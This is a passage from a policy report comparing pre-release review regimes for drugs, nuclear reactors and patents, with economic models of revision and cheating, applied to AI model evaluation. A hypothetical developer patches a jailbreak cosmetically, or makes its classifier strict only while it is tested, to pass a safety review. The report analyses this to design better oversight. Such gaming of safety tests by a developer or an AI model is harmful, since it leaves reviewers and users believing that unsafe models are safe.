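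Two members of the agency's advice group lead the work, each with a separate team that writes a report. The timetable is in EMA's *European Medicines Agency Guidance for Applicants seeking scientific advice and protocol assistance* (2025). The reports are due on about day 20, and the whole group discusses them on about day 30. If the group is willing to reply in writing, the company gets its answer by day 40. If the group disagrees with the plan, or its members disagree with one another, it can invite the company to a meeting on about day 60 and send the answer by day 70. The agency often consults patients as well. A company that doesn't understand the answer can ask for clarification, but new data or a new position normally requires a new request. The agency charges a fee, with reductions for groups such as small companies and developers of drugs for rare diseases.

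The EMA's medicines committee formally adopts the advice and later assesses the company's application to sell the drug. The advice does not legally bind the agency or the company. It still carries considerable weight, because the agency takes into account how closely the company followed it, and the company must give the committee a good justification for any departure. Following the advice improves a drug's chances but does not guarantee approval. The advice concerns how to produce good evidence, and the committee still has to judge whether that evidence shows that the benefits outweigh the risks.

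The European Medicines Agency (EMA) keeps its detailed advice confidential during development, because it thinks disclosure could discourage research. If the drug is approved, however, the public assessment report summarises the company's questions, the main points of the advice and whether the company followed them. EMA has done this for all medicines whose assessment reports it finalised after 1 January 2019. This lets outsiders check what happened to the advice without revealing the drug to rivals years before its launch. EMA publishes no similar summary for drugs that are never approved, so the published cases leave out many of the failures. An AI institute could likewise wait until the day a model is released to publish what it advised and what the developer did about it.

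### Two reviews of reactor designs

The company that designs a nuclear reactor, called the vendor, often sells the design to an electricity company, which then applies for permission to build and run the plant. By the time a regulator considers that application, a basic flaw in the design could be extremely expensive to correct. Canada and the United Kingdom let the vendor ask for an earlier review.

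The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC) offers an optional vendor design review, which its *REGDOC-3.5.4, Pre-Licensing Review of a Vendor's Reactor Design* divides into three phases. In Phase 1, staff check whether the vendor understands Canadian requirements and intends to meet them in 19 areas, including the means of shutting down the reactor, emergency cooling, fire protection and human factors. Phase 1 typically takes eight months to a year and about 5,000 hours of work. In Phase 2, staff review the same areas in more detail and look for "fundamental barriers" to a licence. In Phase 3, the vendor can choose topics from the earlier phases to follow up.

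A fundamental barrier is a shortcoming in the design or the design process that could create a significant risk and has no clear and adequate path to a solution. A serious problem need not be a barrier if there is a plan that is reasonably certain to fix it before anyone applies for a licence to build. Unproven engineering can also be a barrier if the vendor lacks the research to support it. The definition is useful because reviewers must judge the proposed repair as well as the flaw. It also lets them treat an unresolved issue as fixable. When Holtec's SMR-160 reactor finished Phase 1 with issues outstanding, the regulator described them as "foreseen to be resolvable", according to World Nuclear News' *SMR-160 completes first phase of Canadian review*.

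Vendors pay for the review under a service agreement. The full reports are confidential, but the CNSC publishes an executive summary after each phase. Its *Vendor design review* lists ten designs with completed reviews. One of them, the ACR-1000, was the first Canadian advanced reactor to go through all three phases, and its vendor asked for follow-up on eleven topics, according to NS Energy's *CNSC completes Phase 3 of pre-project design review for CANDU reactor*. The process can be slow, and the CNSC still lists Phase 2 of the ARC-100 review, which began in February 2022, as in progress. The CNSC gives priority to vendors with evidence that somebody may build their reactor in Canada, such as a partnership with an electricity company.

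The review does not certify the design, and its conclusions do not bind the Commission, which grants the licences. The CNSC adds that the conclusions do not otherwise influence the Commission's decisions, but that is harder to guarantee. A stated benefit of the review is that staff get to know the design and can assess a later application faster, so their early impressions may well carry over. The licensing review does look again at anything that has changed. For the BWRX-300, a small reactor from GE Hitachi, applicants must clearly document design changes and the regulator will re-evaluate them, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *GE Hitachi's BWRX-300 completes first two phases of design review*.

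Britain's generic design assessment ends in something closer to approval. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) examines a design's safety and security, and the Environment Agency examines its environmental effects. Natural Resources Wales may also take part. According to ONR's guidance, the assessment can come before an application for a nuclear site licence or run alongside it. The first of its three steps sets the scope, the second covers the fundamentals, and the third is a detailed examination.

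During the assessment, the regulators send the vendor three grades of question, which ONR calls queries, observations and issues. They use a query to request information, an observation to identify a possible shortfall that needs further work, and an issue to raise a problem serious enough to prevent a successful outcome. The grades show the vendor which problems it must solve first and make it harder for the vendor to present a serious flaw as a request for more paperwork.

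A successful assessment produces two documents, a Design Acceptance Confirmation from the ONR and a Statement of Design Acceptability from the Environment Agency, according to the UK government's *GDA entry guidance*. The Environment Agency's *New nuclear power stations assessing reactor designs* (2023) describes other possible outcomes that the regulators have introduced without changing the requirements for the two documents. This change is sensible because a regulator that can only pass or fail a nearly acceptable design may be tempted to relax the standard. With more outcomes, it can report how far the design has come without claiming that the work is complete.

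The British regulators also charge vendors for the work, but they publish more of it than the Canadians do, including reports on their findings. The vendor publishes information about its design and invites comments from the public. In *The GDA process*, the developers of the UK HPR1000, a reactor based on a Chinese design, emphasise that the assessment separates questions about the design from questions about a particular site. This saves repeated work if a company wants to build the same reactor in several places.

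Neither document gives permission to build. The operator still needs a site licence and other permits, and the regulators must still consider any design changes and local matters such as flooding. But the ONR has publicly accepted the generic design and also decides on the site licence, so it would need a good reason to reopen a settled point. The Canadian regulator is freer to change its mind after its review, and the vendor has less to rely on. An electricity company choosing a reactor may not notice the difference, since vendors in both countries can use a completed review to promote their designs.

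### Who has to prove what

Even when early feedback is advisory, the applicant still needs a favourable final decision and must supply the proof. Under the eCFR, the FDA can refuse a drug if tests show that it is unsafe, if the results fail to show that it is safe, or if there is too little information to tell. The company must explain why it left out any study it sponsored, which makes it harder to run several trials and submit only the most favourable. In Canada, an applicant for a reactor licence must show that the design and its safety case are adequate, even if the vendor has completed the earlier review.

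Tamarack has no such burden. The testing institute had to find the thriller jailbreak, and if it had run out of time first, Tamarack could have released Wren with no serious finding against it. The skin-patch company can't benefit from an unfinished review, because it can't sell the patch without a decision in its favour. Delay costs both companies money, but it gives the patch company a reason to produce evidence sooner and Tamarack a reason to keep the testing short.

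Putting the burden of proof on the company has a weakness, because the company usually runs the tests. It chooses which tests to propose and has years of contact with the regulator in which to argue for an easier study. Early advice can help by letting the regulator object to a weak test before the company has spent money on it. After a trial with thousands of patients, that objection is much harder to make, and the company has far more reason to fight it.

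The table below compares the procedures. Its last column refers to the later approval or licence, because most of the early reviews cannot block anything themselves.

| Procedure | Who starts it | Rounds allowed | Publicity | Can the final decision block release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US device Pre-Submission | The company | No fixed limit; one request at a time recommended | Confidential, subject to freedom-of-information law | Yes |
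| US complete response letter | The FDA, after the company applies | No fixed limit on resubmissions | Database of letters; disclosure policy under revision in September 2026 | Yes; the letter itself withholds approval |
| US special protocol assessment | The company, before the study begins | Resubmission possible after a "no agreement" letter | Generally confidential | Yes, even if the company keeps to the agreed protocol |
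| European scientific advice | The company | New request for new data or a new position | Summary after the drug wins approval | Yes |
| Canadian vendor design review | The vendor | Three phases, the last for follow-up | Executive summary of each phase | Yes, when an operator seeks a licence |
| UK generic design assessment | The vendor or a group of companies | Three steps, with questions throughout | Regulators' reports and design information | Yes, when an operator seeks a site licence |

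## What theory predicts when a developer can revise and try again

The FDA lets a drug company resubmit a refused application as often as it likes, while a patent owner before the Board may revise its motion only once. A small model can show how much the outcome depends on the number of tries and on what the developer does between them. The model's figures are invented, and its test is slightly more accurate than the one in the earlier example of 100 AI models.

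### Repeated tries without repair

Developers submit 1,000 products, and 200 of them have a serious flaw. The test fails 90% of flawed products and 5% of sound ones. If each developer gets only one try, 20 flawed products and 760 sound ones pass, so about 2.6% of the products that pass are flawed.

Now suppose that every developer may try five times, and that those with flawed products make only cosmetic changes. If each result is independent of the last, a flawed product has a 0.9⁵, or about 59%, chance of failing all five tests. The other 41% of flawed products pass, so 82 reach the market. Almost all of the 800 sound products pass too, so about 9.3% of cleared products are flawed, although the test is as accurate as before. With unlimited tries, every product would eventually pass, and the review would only delay releases.

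Academic conferences have the same trouble with rejected papers. *A System-Level Analysis of Conference Peer Review* (2023) uses the term "resubmission gap" for the difference between the threshold a conference sets and the one that accepted papers meet after authors resubmit rejected papers. A reviewer who expects retries can make the test stricter. For a flawed product to have only a 10% chance of passing within five tries, each test would have to catch about 98% of flawed products. Such a test would probably fail more sound products too, but their developers could also try again. If it failed a fifth of sound products each time, hardly any would fail five times in a row, so the main effect on their developers would be delay.

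The 41% depends heavily on the assumption that tries are independent. If the test instead always misses one flaw in ten and always catches the other nine, it still catches 90% of flawed products. But a flawed product that fails once will fail again, so allowing five tries lets through no more flawed products than allowing one. Real tests probably fall somewhere in between. A cosmetic change aimed at the prompts the model failed can also raise the chance of passing far above the 10% for a random retry.

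### Repairs between tries

Now suppose developers get two tries and really fix a share *r* of the flawed products that fail the first test. A repaired product passes as often as a sound one. Developers make only cosmetic changes to the rest, which keep their 10% chance of passing. Of the 200 flawed products, 180 fail the first test. The second test then passes 18 × (1 − *r*) products that are still flawed, 171 × *r* repaired products, and 38 of the 40 sound products that had failed by mistake.

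| Arrangement | Flawed products released | Sound or repaired products released | Flawed share of releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| One test, refusal final | 20 | 760 | 2.6% |
| Five tries, no real repairs | 82 | 800 | 9.3% |
| Two tries, no real repairs | 38 | 798 | 4.5% |
| Two tries, half really repaired | 29 | 884 | 3.2% |
| Two tries, 76% really repaired | 24 | 927 | 2.6% |
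| Two tries, all really repaired | 20 | 969 | 2.0% |

The flawed share returns to 2.6% only when *r* is about 76%. Below that, a customer who picks a cleared product at random is more likely to get a flawed one than if refusals had been final. If specific feedback gave cosmetic changes a 60% chance of passing, *r* would have to reach 95% to do this.

The number of flawed releases is 38 − 18*r*, which exceeds the 20 of a single final test unless every repair is real. Whether the second try is worthwhile depends on how bad the flaw is. If 76% of repairs are real, the second try adds about 38 sound or repaired products for each extra flawed one, and if none are real, it adds about two. A regulator of headache pills might accept 38 to one, but a reviewer of an AI model that could help someone grow a dangerous virus might not.

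Even if developers get five tries and make no real repairs, review keeps 118 of the 200 flawed products off the market. But that protection comes from the reviewer's power to refuse a release. If the reviewer can only advise, and every developer releases its product after one revision, the number of flawed releases is 200 − 180*r*, or 64 when 76% of the failed products get a real repair. Developers would have to make real repairs to about 97% of failed products to bring the flawed share down to 2.6%.

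### When a cosmetic change is cheaper

The share *r* results from developers' choices. In the earlier example, Tamarack could retrain Wren's classifier in three weeks or block the thriller wording in an afternoon. Suppose the reviewer can block release, a real repair always passes, and a cosmetic change passes with probability *q*. If the cosmetic change fails, Tamarack must then make the real repair and go through an extra round of review.

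Let *D* be the cost of a week's delay, *T* the number of weeks a real repair takes, *w* the length of the extra round in weeks and *f* the fee for it. Let *P* be the penalty Tamarack can expect, on average, if it releases Wren with the flaw still there. The real repair costs *D* × *T*. The cosmetic change costs *P* if it passes and *D* × (*T* + *w*) + *f* if it fails. Weighting these by their probabilities and rearranging, the cosmetic change is cheaper when

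*q* × (*D* × *T* − *P*) > (1 − *q*) × (*D* × *w* + *f*).

The left side is the expected saving if the cosmetic change passes, and the right side is the expected cost if it is caught. If there is no fee or penalty, *D* cancels out, because both sides are then weeks of delay multiplied by *D*. A developer that loses $10 million a week therefore makes the same choice as one that loses $10,000. If the repair takes three weeks and an extra round takes one, the cosmetic change saves money on average whenever its chance of passing is above 25%.

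Commercial pressure affects the choice when there are fees or penalties, because these do not grow with the cost of delay. Suppose that *q* is 60%, the fee is $0.5 million, and there is a 10% chance that the flaw will be discovered after release and cost Tamarack $20 million. *P* is then $2 million. The real repair is cheaper if a week's delay costs less than $1 million, and the cosmetic change is cheaper if it costs more. If Tamarack loses $2 million a week, the real repair costs $6 million and the cosmetic change costs $4.6 million on average.

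The table shows how far each figure would have to move, with the others unchanged, before Tamarack preferred the real repair.

| Figure | At the start | Real repair is cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a cosmetic change passes | 60% | Below 38% |
| Time needed for a real repair | 3 weeks | Below 1.8 weeks |
| Length of the extra round | 1 week | Above 2.75 weeks |
| Fee for the extra round | $0.5 million | Above $4 million |
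| Cost if the flaw comes to light | $20 million | Above $43 million |

The effect of specific feedback depends on its form. A reviewer who explains why the classifier failed may save Tamarack's engineers a week of searching, while a list of the failed prompts mostly helps them block those prompts. A held-back test makes a cosmetic change less likely to pass and doesn't slow the real repair. If it brings the chance of passing below 25%, the cosmetic change is never worthwhile, however much a week of delay costs. Fees and penalties have to rise with the commercial stakes to have the same effect. A longer extra round also discourages cosmetic changes, but it hurts developers whose sound products fail by mistake.

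A held-back test loses most of its effect if the reviewer cannot block release. Tamarack then compares a $6 million delay with an expected penalty of $2 million, and launches. The held-back test changes this decision only if failing it costs Tamarack money. If the reviewer publishes the result and the test catches 90% of cosmetic changes, the bad publicity would have to cost Tamarack at least $4.4 million for delay to be the better choice.

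The calculation assumes Tamarack knows all these figures and cares only about money. Staff who refuse to ship a dangerous model, or managers who worry about the company's long-term reputation, would have the same effect as a larger penalty. A developer that merely hopes its quick fix is a real one would make more cosmetic changes than the formula predicts.

### Who submits in the first place

A review also affects which products developers submit, so the flawed share of submissions would not stay at 20%. A developer that knows its product is flawed still has a 10% chance of passing a single test, so it gains by submitting whenever clearance is worth more than ten times the cost of a submission. If such developers raised the flawed share of submissions to 30%, the flawed share of cleared products would rise from 2.6% to 4.3%. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (2022) warns that applicants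 can exploit a regulator that ignores their profit motive. It proposes a contract that caps the applicant's reward according to the strength of the evidence. Under such a contract, a developer with weak evidence might be allowed only a small paid launch.

Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea to AI in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*. In their model, a provider pays an entry fee and chooses a licence that caps its price according to its test results. A good set of licences lets compliant providers make a profit, while other providers stay out because they cannot expect to earn back the fee. The paper proves that such licences exist only if the failing products form a closed, convex set, which in practice means that any random mixture of failing models must also count as failing.

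A checklist usually violates this condition. Suppose a model must block at least 65% of dangerous requests about biology and 65% of those about hacking. One model blocks 90% and 50%, another blocks 50% and 90%, and both fail. A provider that sends each request to one of the two at random blocks 70% in both areas and passes without having improved either model. The regulator could fail all such mixtures, but it would then also reject a provider whose single model blocks 70% in both areas.

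Carpenter and Ting, in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (2007), found that higher submission costs can let more bad products through. In their model, a firm knows more about its product than the regulator does, and it can run up to two public experiments before submitting the product or withdrawing it. The regulator often can't tell a good product from one just below its standard, so it rejects some doubtful submissions at random, just often enough that a firm with a weak product gains nothing by submitting.

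For example, suppose approval is worth $100 million to a firm with a weak product and a submission costs $10 million. The regulator can keep that firm indifferent by accepting 10% of doubtful submissions. If the cost doubles, that share rises to 20%. The mix of good and weak products stays the same, so the regulator approves twice as many weak ones. The fee for an extra round in the Tamarack example does not have this effect, because the reviewer there applies a fixed test and doesn't treat the developer's willingness to pay as a sign of quality. A rejection also ends the game in Carpenter and Ting's model, so they did not study fees for trying again.

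Their model also predicts that the effect of a firm's size on wrongful approvals depends on how long the firm tests, because large firms can test more cheaply. After short testing, the regulator should wrongly approve more products from large firms. Small firms find tests expensive and are more tempted to submit weak products early, so the regulator rejects more of their early submissions. After long testing, the regulator should wrongly approve more products from small firms, because a small firm that has kept paying for costly tests seems confident in its product, and the regulator is more lenient as a result.

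Carpenter and Ting checked the predictions against American drug approvals, counting later safety warnings and foreign withdrawals as signs of a mistaken approval. The results for large firms with long development times fitted the theory. The evidence for short development times was weaker, and the only statistically significant result came from 18 drugs. Support for the prediction about submission costs was inconsistent. A regulator's fees can also be small compared with the cost of delay. An application fee was $573,500 in the 2004 fiscal year, which is less than two days of sales based on the FDA's 1992 estimate that an extra month on the market earned a company $10 million on average.

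### Asking for more evidence

A reviewer can also ask the developer to keep testing. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models a company that pays for research and publishes the results as they arrive. The company profits from approval whether or not the product is good. The regulator gains from approving a good product and loses from approving a bad one, but pays nothing for the research.

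If a bad product does four times as much harm as a good one does good, the regulator breaks even when it is 80% sure that the product is good. If the company can make only one take-it-or-leave-it request, it stops its research and applies as soon as the evidence reaches 80%, and the regulator approves. One in five approved products is bad, and on average the regulator gains nothing from the review.

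A regulator that can ask for more evidence holds out for a higher standard, so it approves fewer bad products. But the company expects longer and more expensive research, so it gives up sooner when early results are discouraging, and some of the products it abandons are good. Both sides are better off if the regulator commits to a somewhat lower standard before the research begins, because the company then has more reason to continue. This supports arrangements such as the FDA's special protocol assessment over advice that the reviewer can freely revise, at least where the company cannot shape its product to fit the standard.

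If research is free and delay does no harm, a committed regulator makes no errors of either kind. But Henry and Ottaviani found that when research is expensive enough, or delay harmful enough, society does best under the take-it-or-leave-it request. The regulator ignores the company's research costs and profits, so it demands too much evidence. This result favours a developer in a hurry, but it rests on assumptions that may not suit frontier AI. Henry and Ottaviani count the company's profit as part of society's gain and leave out harm to anyone whose interests neither side represents. Their regulator can still refuse the product. Research in their model only reveals whether the product is good, so more research never leads to a repair.

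More intensive testing can also make faking more attractive. In Cetemen and Dilmé (2026), *Dynamic Test Design*, an agent is permanently good or bad, and a bad one can pay to imitate a good one. Suppose faking costs a bad developer $1 million a week, and clearance is worth $50 million more to it than further testing. If testing were intensive enough to give a good product more than a 2% chance of passing each week, the bad developer would fake. The reviewer therefore has to keep that chance to 2%, and a good developer waits 50 weeks on average. If faking cost $5 million a week, the reviewer could test five times as intensively, and the average wait would fall to ten weeks. Fresh, unpredictable prompts might raise the cost of faking by making imitation harder. In equilibrium, the reviewer either decides correctly after a delay or decides at once and risks a mistake. A bad agent can't become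 good in this model, so it leaves out the main benefit of feedback.

### What to test and what to hide

The best test depends on whether developers are likely to repair the product or fake the result. *Multi-dimensional Test Design* (Qiu and Shan, 2025) compares the two cases for a product that must meet two criteria. In its model, the reviewer's first priority is to avoid clearing an unqualified product, and the second is to clear as many qualified ones as possible.

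If developers can only fake improvements, the reviewer should set the tests above the true standard and give them one after the other in a fixed order. The stricter tests keep out the fakes but also some sound products, and testing in sequence lets more of those sound products through because it is easier to pass. If developers really improve their products, the reviewer should set the tests at the true standard and give them together. A developer then has to meet both criteria at once, so any product that passes is good enough.

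Qiu and Shan give the example of a bank that must hold enough easily sold assets and keep its borrowing within limits. If the regulator checks these one at a time, the bank can buy such assets for the first check and sell them before the second. Tamarack could similarly make its classifier very strict for a safety test, then loosen it for a test of how many harmless requests it blocks. Testing both on the same version of Wren would prevent this. The advice about the pass mark is harder to follow, because a reviewer seldom knows in advance whether a developer will repair or fake. The theoretical model also leaves out measurement error, but even an honest AI test gives somewhat different results from day to day.

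Developers also tend to focus on work the reviewer can see. Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson (2007), in *Regulatory Quality Under Imperfect Oversight*, studied government agencies whose overseer can only veto their new rules. They found that oversight can improve the rules, but agencies put too much work into what the overseer can observe and too little into the rest. A developer might likewise produce a long safety report and neglect a flaw that the reviewer cannot test for.

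Hiding how the reviewer will score a product can spread the developer's effort more evenly. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, modelled a worker with two tasks who knows which is easier. If the worker also knows how much each task counts, they put too much effort into the easier one. If the employer instead chooses the weights at random afterwards, a cautious worker does some of each to limit the risk, but will want higher pay for bearing it. They proved that a transparent scheme is better if the worker has no private information or isn't cautious enough, or if the employer doesn't much need both tasks done.

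The requirement that developers be cautious may not hold for AI companies, because a large developer with many products may be willing to gamble on which safeguards the reviewer will examine. But held-back tests do not rely entirely on caution. In the Tamarack calculation, they work even on a company that cares only about average outcomes.

### Penalties and limits after release

A penalty for harm after release gives developers a reason to find flaws themselves, but it may be too small. In *Liability Design with Information Acquisition*, Poggi and Strulovici (2020) studied a firm that can test a product before launch and pays for any damage it does, up to a limit below the full harm. Suppose a dangerous product would do $1 billion of harm, but the firm can lose at most $100 million. A launch would earn the firm $50 million and bring society benefits of $200 million. With no time for more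 tests, the firm would launch if the chance that the product is dangerous were below 50%, but a launch would benefit society on average only if that chance were below 20%.

Poggi and Strulovici proved that, under conditions like these, the firm tests too little even if it always faces the maximum penalty. Lowering the penalty for firms that had stronger evidence of safety before launch can make them test more. Tamarack, for example, would face a smaller penalty if it could show that the classifier had held up against new disguises. The court or regulator would have to be able to verify that evidence, since a developer could otherwise get the smaller penalty by running a superficial test.

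Liability can also discourage useful activity. In *Regulation with Experimentation*, Loseto, Henry and Ottaviani (2022) conclude that the law should shield activities from liability when they have large benefits for others, and use liability to curb excessive experimentation when those benefits are small. They also argue that regulators who require prior authorisation should be lenient. For a frontier model, the benefits and the possible harm to others may both be large, so the size of the benefits alone cannot determine how strict the law should be.

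A developer may also learn about dangers that the regulator knows nothing about. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, looked for the rule that does best in the worst case, whatever the developer might learn. They found that the regulator should charge a fixed fee at the start and nothing more as development proceeds, and set a hard limit on how far development may go. Without the limit, a developer that sees no disaster can grow a little more confident each month, and may keep going even when the regulator, with the same information, would want to stop. The regulator should move the limit only when it learns something itself.

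For a staged AI release, such a limit could be a cap on users that the reviewer raises after its own tests rather than in response to the developer's assurances. Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that development is irreversible and that the developer always wants to go at least as far as the regulator does. The irreversibility assumption fits open-weight models best.

### What no model can settle

Theoretical models cannot determine how many sound releases justify accepting one flawed release, or what counts as a serious flaw. Their reviewers are also simpler than real ones: they apply a test or weigh evidence, but they don't run short of staff or face pressure from a minister who wants the launch to go ahead.

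Experiments on reused tests can help estimate the chance that a cosmetic change will pass. The share of flawed products that get a real repair is harder to estimate, because a reviewer can't infer it from how many products pass the second time. In the two-try example, 220 products fail the first test. If half of the flawed ones get a real repair and cosmetic changes pass 10% of the time, about 60% of the 220 pass the second test. If none get a real repair and cosmetic changes pass 52% of the time, about 60% also pass. The reviewer would see the same improvement in both cases, but 29 flawed products would be released in the first and about 114 in the second. To tell the cases apart, someone would have to run a held-back test or wait to see what goes wrong after release.

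## What patent and drug records show about revision

Official records usually show whether an applicant passed after revising, but not whether the revision fixed anything. Patent records are more useful than most because the patent office keeps the text of each claim before and after a change. Drugs matter more to people's safety, but outsiders see much less of what changed between one drug application and the next.

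### Motions to amend before and during the pilot

The US patent office's pilot programme came close to a before-and-after test of non-binding feedback. From March 2019, an owner defending a patent before the Patent Trial and Appeal Board could ask for preliminary guidance on its substitute claims and then revise them. USPTO's *Motion to Amend (MTA) Study* (2024) compares motions under the pilot with earlier ones. Up to March 2024, the Board decided 173 pilot motions and granted 41 (24%) at least in part. Before the pilot, the rate was 14% (46 of 335 motions), according to Bowen and Nesler (2020), in *The Impact of the PTAB's Motion to Amend Pilot Program*.

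Early accounts of the pilot gave other baselines. Kilpatrick Townsend's *New Pilot Program* put the success rate at 19.1% for the year before the pilot began, while others put it at about 10%, but these figures are consistent because they cover different periods. Kenton, Khanduri and Tang (2022), in *A Niche Within a Niche*, counted decisions by year and technology, and their counts for 2013 to 2018 add up to 24 successes in 243 motions, or 10%. That average includes early years in which patent owners almost always lost. Managing IP's *PTAB has granted six of 118 reviewed motions to amend* reported a success rate of 5% at that stage.

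In the table, the first four rows come from the counts by Kenton and colleagues and the last two from the patent office's data.

| Motions | Decided | Granted at least in part | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decided 2013–2016 | 156 | 7 | 4% |
| Decided 2017–2018 | 87 | 17 | 20% |
| Decided 2019 | 73 | 14 | 19% |
| Decided 2020–2021 | 122 | 28 | 23% |
| All motions from before the pilot | 335 | 46 | 14% |
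| All motions under the pilot, to March 2024 | 173 | 41 | 24% |

The big improvement came in 2017, two years before the pilot. Kenton and colleagues think the likely cause was that year's ruling in *Aqua Products v. Matal*. The Federal Circuit held that the Board could not make owners prove that their substitute claims were patentable, which left challengers to prove that the claims were unpatentable. A trial takes about a year, so almost every motion decided in 2019 had gone through the procedure used before the pilot. From 2017 to 2019 the Board granted 31 of 160 motions, or 19%. The success rate under the pilot was only about four points higher than this more recent baseline, and with so few motions a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

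The first results had looked much better. Bowen and Nesler found that, in trials that began in roughly the first year of the pilot, patent owners had won 11 of the 36 motions decided by the time they wrote, or 31%. Rajan and Goldberg (2024) report in *Trending at the PTAB* that the Board denied every motion it addressed in its final decisions from October 2023 to February 2024.

More recent data count individual claims instead of motions. By the end of July 2026, the Board had granted 703 substitute claims and denied 3,815 (Finnegan, 2026). In March 2024, the totals were 623 and 3,371 (Mondaq, *IPR and PGR Statistics for Final Written Decisions Issued in March 2024*, 2024). The Board therefore granted 80 of 524 claims between those dates, or 15%, about the same as its long-run average. This figure is not comparable with the 24% for motions because one motion can contain many claims, but it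 gives no sign that owners have done better since the office made the pilot's options permanent. The Board also takes fewer challenges to trial now, so recent cases may differ from earlier ones.

### What owners did with the guidance

Most of the guidance was unfavourable. Kenton and colleagues looked at 129 proceedings in which the Board gave guidance between 2019 and 2021. In 117 of them, the Board saw a reasonable likelihood that at least some of the substitute claims were unpatentable. In 71, it thought the owner had not shown that the motion was likely to meet the formal requirements.

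USPTO reported that by March 2024, patent owners had filed a revised motion in 143 of the 264 cases with guidance from the Board, but in only one of the 34 cases without it. The rules let owners revise with or without guidance. Owners who already plan to revise may be more likely to ask for guidance, so the guidance probably does not account for the whole difference.

By the end of 2021, the Board had ruled on the merits of 67 of the motions that had received guidance, and owners had won 18 of them, or 27%. Owners won 11 of the 56 motions they revised (20%) and seven of the 11 they left alone (64%). The revised motions were mostly the weaker ones, because an owner with favourable guidance has little reason to revise, so the lower success rate does not show that revising a motion harms it. The records include no comparison group of equally weak motions whose owners got no guidance.

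A revision can also introduce a new fault. In one case, the patent owner Shenzhen Svakom replaced its first amendments with new ones, which included a requirement that one time period be twice as long as another. The original application mentioned periods of 5 and 10 seconds, but the Board decided that this did not disclose a general rule of doubling. The claim therefore contained new matter, and the motion failed.

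Rajan and Goldberg nevertheless see an advantage in Svakom's approach of making some amendments in the first motion and very different ones in the second. The challenger has only five or six weeks to oppose a revised motion, half the time it gets for the original, and may not find new prior art quickly enough. Critics of the pilot had feared this tactic, and at least some lawyers consider it good strategy, though it is unclear how many patent owners use it.

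The records also give an early indication of how often the Board departs from its guidance, as it did in the Medytox case. Kenton and colleagues found only three decided cases in which the guidance was favourable on both the formal requirements and patentability, and the owner won all three. In six cases the Board had seen no reasonable likelihood that the claims were unpatentable, and it later granted four of the six motions. Bowen and Nesler found six decided cases in which the owner kept the original motion despite unfavourable guidance, and the Board granted four of them at least in part. Owners who persist despite unfavourable guidance probably have unusually good arguments, so the odds for other owners are probably worse.

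### How far examination narrows claims

Ordinary patent examination produces far more data than the Board's trials. In *Patent Claims and Patent Scope*, Marco, Sarnoff and deGrazia (2016) measured how much a patent covers by the number and length of its independent claims, which are those that do not refer back to another claim. A longer claim usually lists more features and is therefore narrower. They found that examination tends to narrow patents on both measures, with larger changes when it lasts longer. Applications that started with narrower claims were more likely to succeed and took less time.

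A claim's length doesn't show whether a concession is real or cosmetic. Specifying a green lid would lengthen the travel cup claim, and so would moving the patch into the spout. In *Screening Property Rights for Innovation*, Matcham and Schankerman (2023) tried to measure what claims mean instead. They used software that learns the meaning of words from their context to turn each claim into a list of numbers, then calculated its distance from every claim in an earlier patent. Their data covered about 20 million claims and 55 million decisions from 2010 to 2015.

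To set a minimum distance for a valid claim, they found the smallest distance each examiner had ever accepted and used the strictest of these. Finally, they fitted a model in which applicants deliberately "pad" their claims, asking for more than the invention deserves, and examiners negotiate them down over several rounds.

About 83% of initial patent claims fell below the standard, but only 7% of the claims in granted patents did. Because a patent usually has several claims, 19% of patents had at least one that was invalid by this measure. Most of these fell only slightly short. The average applicant padded claims by 8%, and one in ten padded them by 31% or more. Each round of negotiation narrowed the claims by an estimated 25%. In the January 2026 version of the study, Phillips and Schankerman's *How well does patent screening work?*, the share of initial claims below the standard was 81%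 rather than 83%.

The drop from 83% to 7% overstates how much applicants repaired, because some of the weakest applications never became patents. Examiners also mistakenly rejected valid claims. About 36% of abandoned applications contained at least one valid claim.

About two-thirds of patent applications that fail in the first round seem to succeed later. Of 4.8 million applications in data that Matcham and Schankerman collected, 70% led to a patent, and examination took about three years and 2.4 rounds on average. In their model, only 11.5% of applications succeeded in the first round. The two-thirds estimate combines these two percentages, which do not cover exactly the same applications.

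Patent applicants can keep paying for new rounds, so a recorded failure is always partly the applicant's choice. In *The Harvard USPTO Patent Dataset*, Suzgun, Melas-Kyriazi and colleagues (2022) assembled 4.5 million applications and counted an application as rejected only if the applicant had abandoned it after an unfavourable letter. A high success rate after revision may therefore mean that weak applicants gave up early.

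### New drugs on the first try and later

A drug company can improve its evidence, its choice of dose, its factory or its label, but it usually cannot change the drug itself without starting again. Sacks and colleagues (2014) followed 302 new drugs in *Scientific and Regulatory Reasons for Delay and Denial of FDA Approval of Initial Applications for New Drugs, 2000–2012*. The FDA approved 151 of them on the first try. Of the other 151, it approved 71 (47%) by the end of the study after the companies resubmitted, with a median delay of 435 days.

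The researchers also recorded what was wrong with each failed application. Safety problems were about equally common among the drugs that never won approval (54%) and those that won it later (52%). Doubts about whether the drug worked were much more common among those never approved (76% against 39%). One would expect this pattern if resubmission mainly rewarded real repairs, because a company can't make a useless drug work by rewriting the application. It could also mean that the FDA was willing to accept a safety problem if the label carried a stronger warning.

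Some of the flaws were in how the trials were planned. In 24 of the 151 failed first applications, the FDA was uncertain about the dose, and in 20 the company had measured an outcome that did not adequately reflect benefit to patients. Early advice could have caught many of these flaws.

First-round approval may have become somewhat more common since the earlier study. The FDA's annual reports on new drugs give rates of 84% for 2023 (46 of 55 drugs) and 74% for 2024 (37 of 50), but they count only the drugs approved that year. Counted the same way, the rate in the earlier study was 68% (151 of 222), so any increase is much smaller than a comparison of 84% with 50% would suggest.

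### Following European scientific advice

Two studies found that companies which follow the European Medicines Agency's advice are more likely to get their drugs approved. *Factors associated with success of market authorisation applications for pharmaceutical drugs submitted to the European Medicines Agency* (Regnstrom and colleagues, 2010) examined 188 applications with an outcome between 2004 and 2007, of which 137 succeeded. Asking for advice was not clearly linked to success, but following it was. The researchers judged compliance on three points: the main outcome the trial measured, the treatment it used for comparison, and the statistical methods. Companies had received advice on at least one of these points for 59 applications, and had followed it in 39. Larger companies also succeeded more often.

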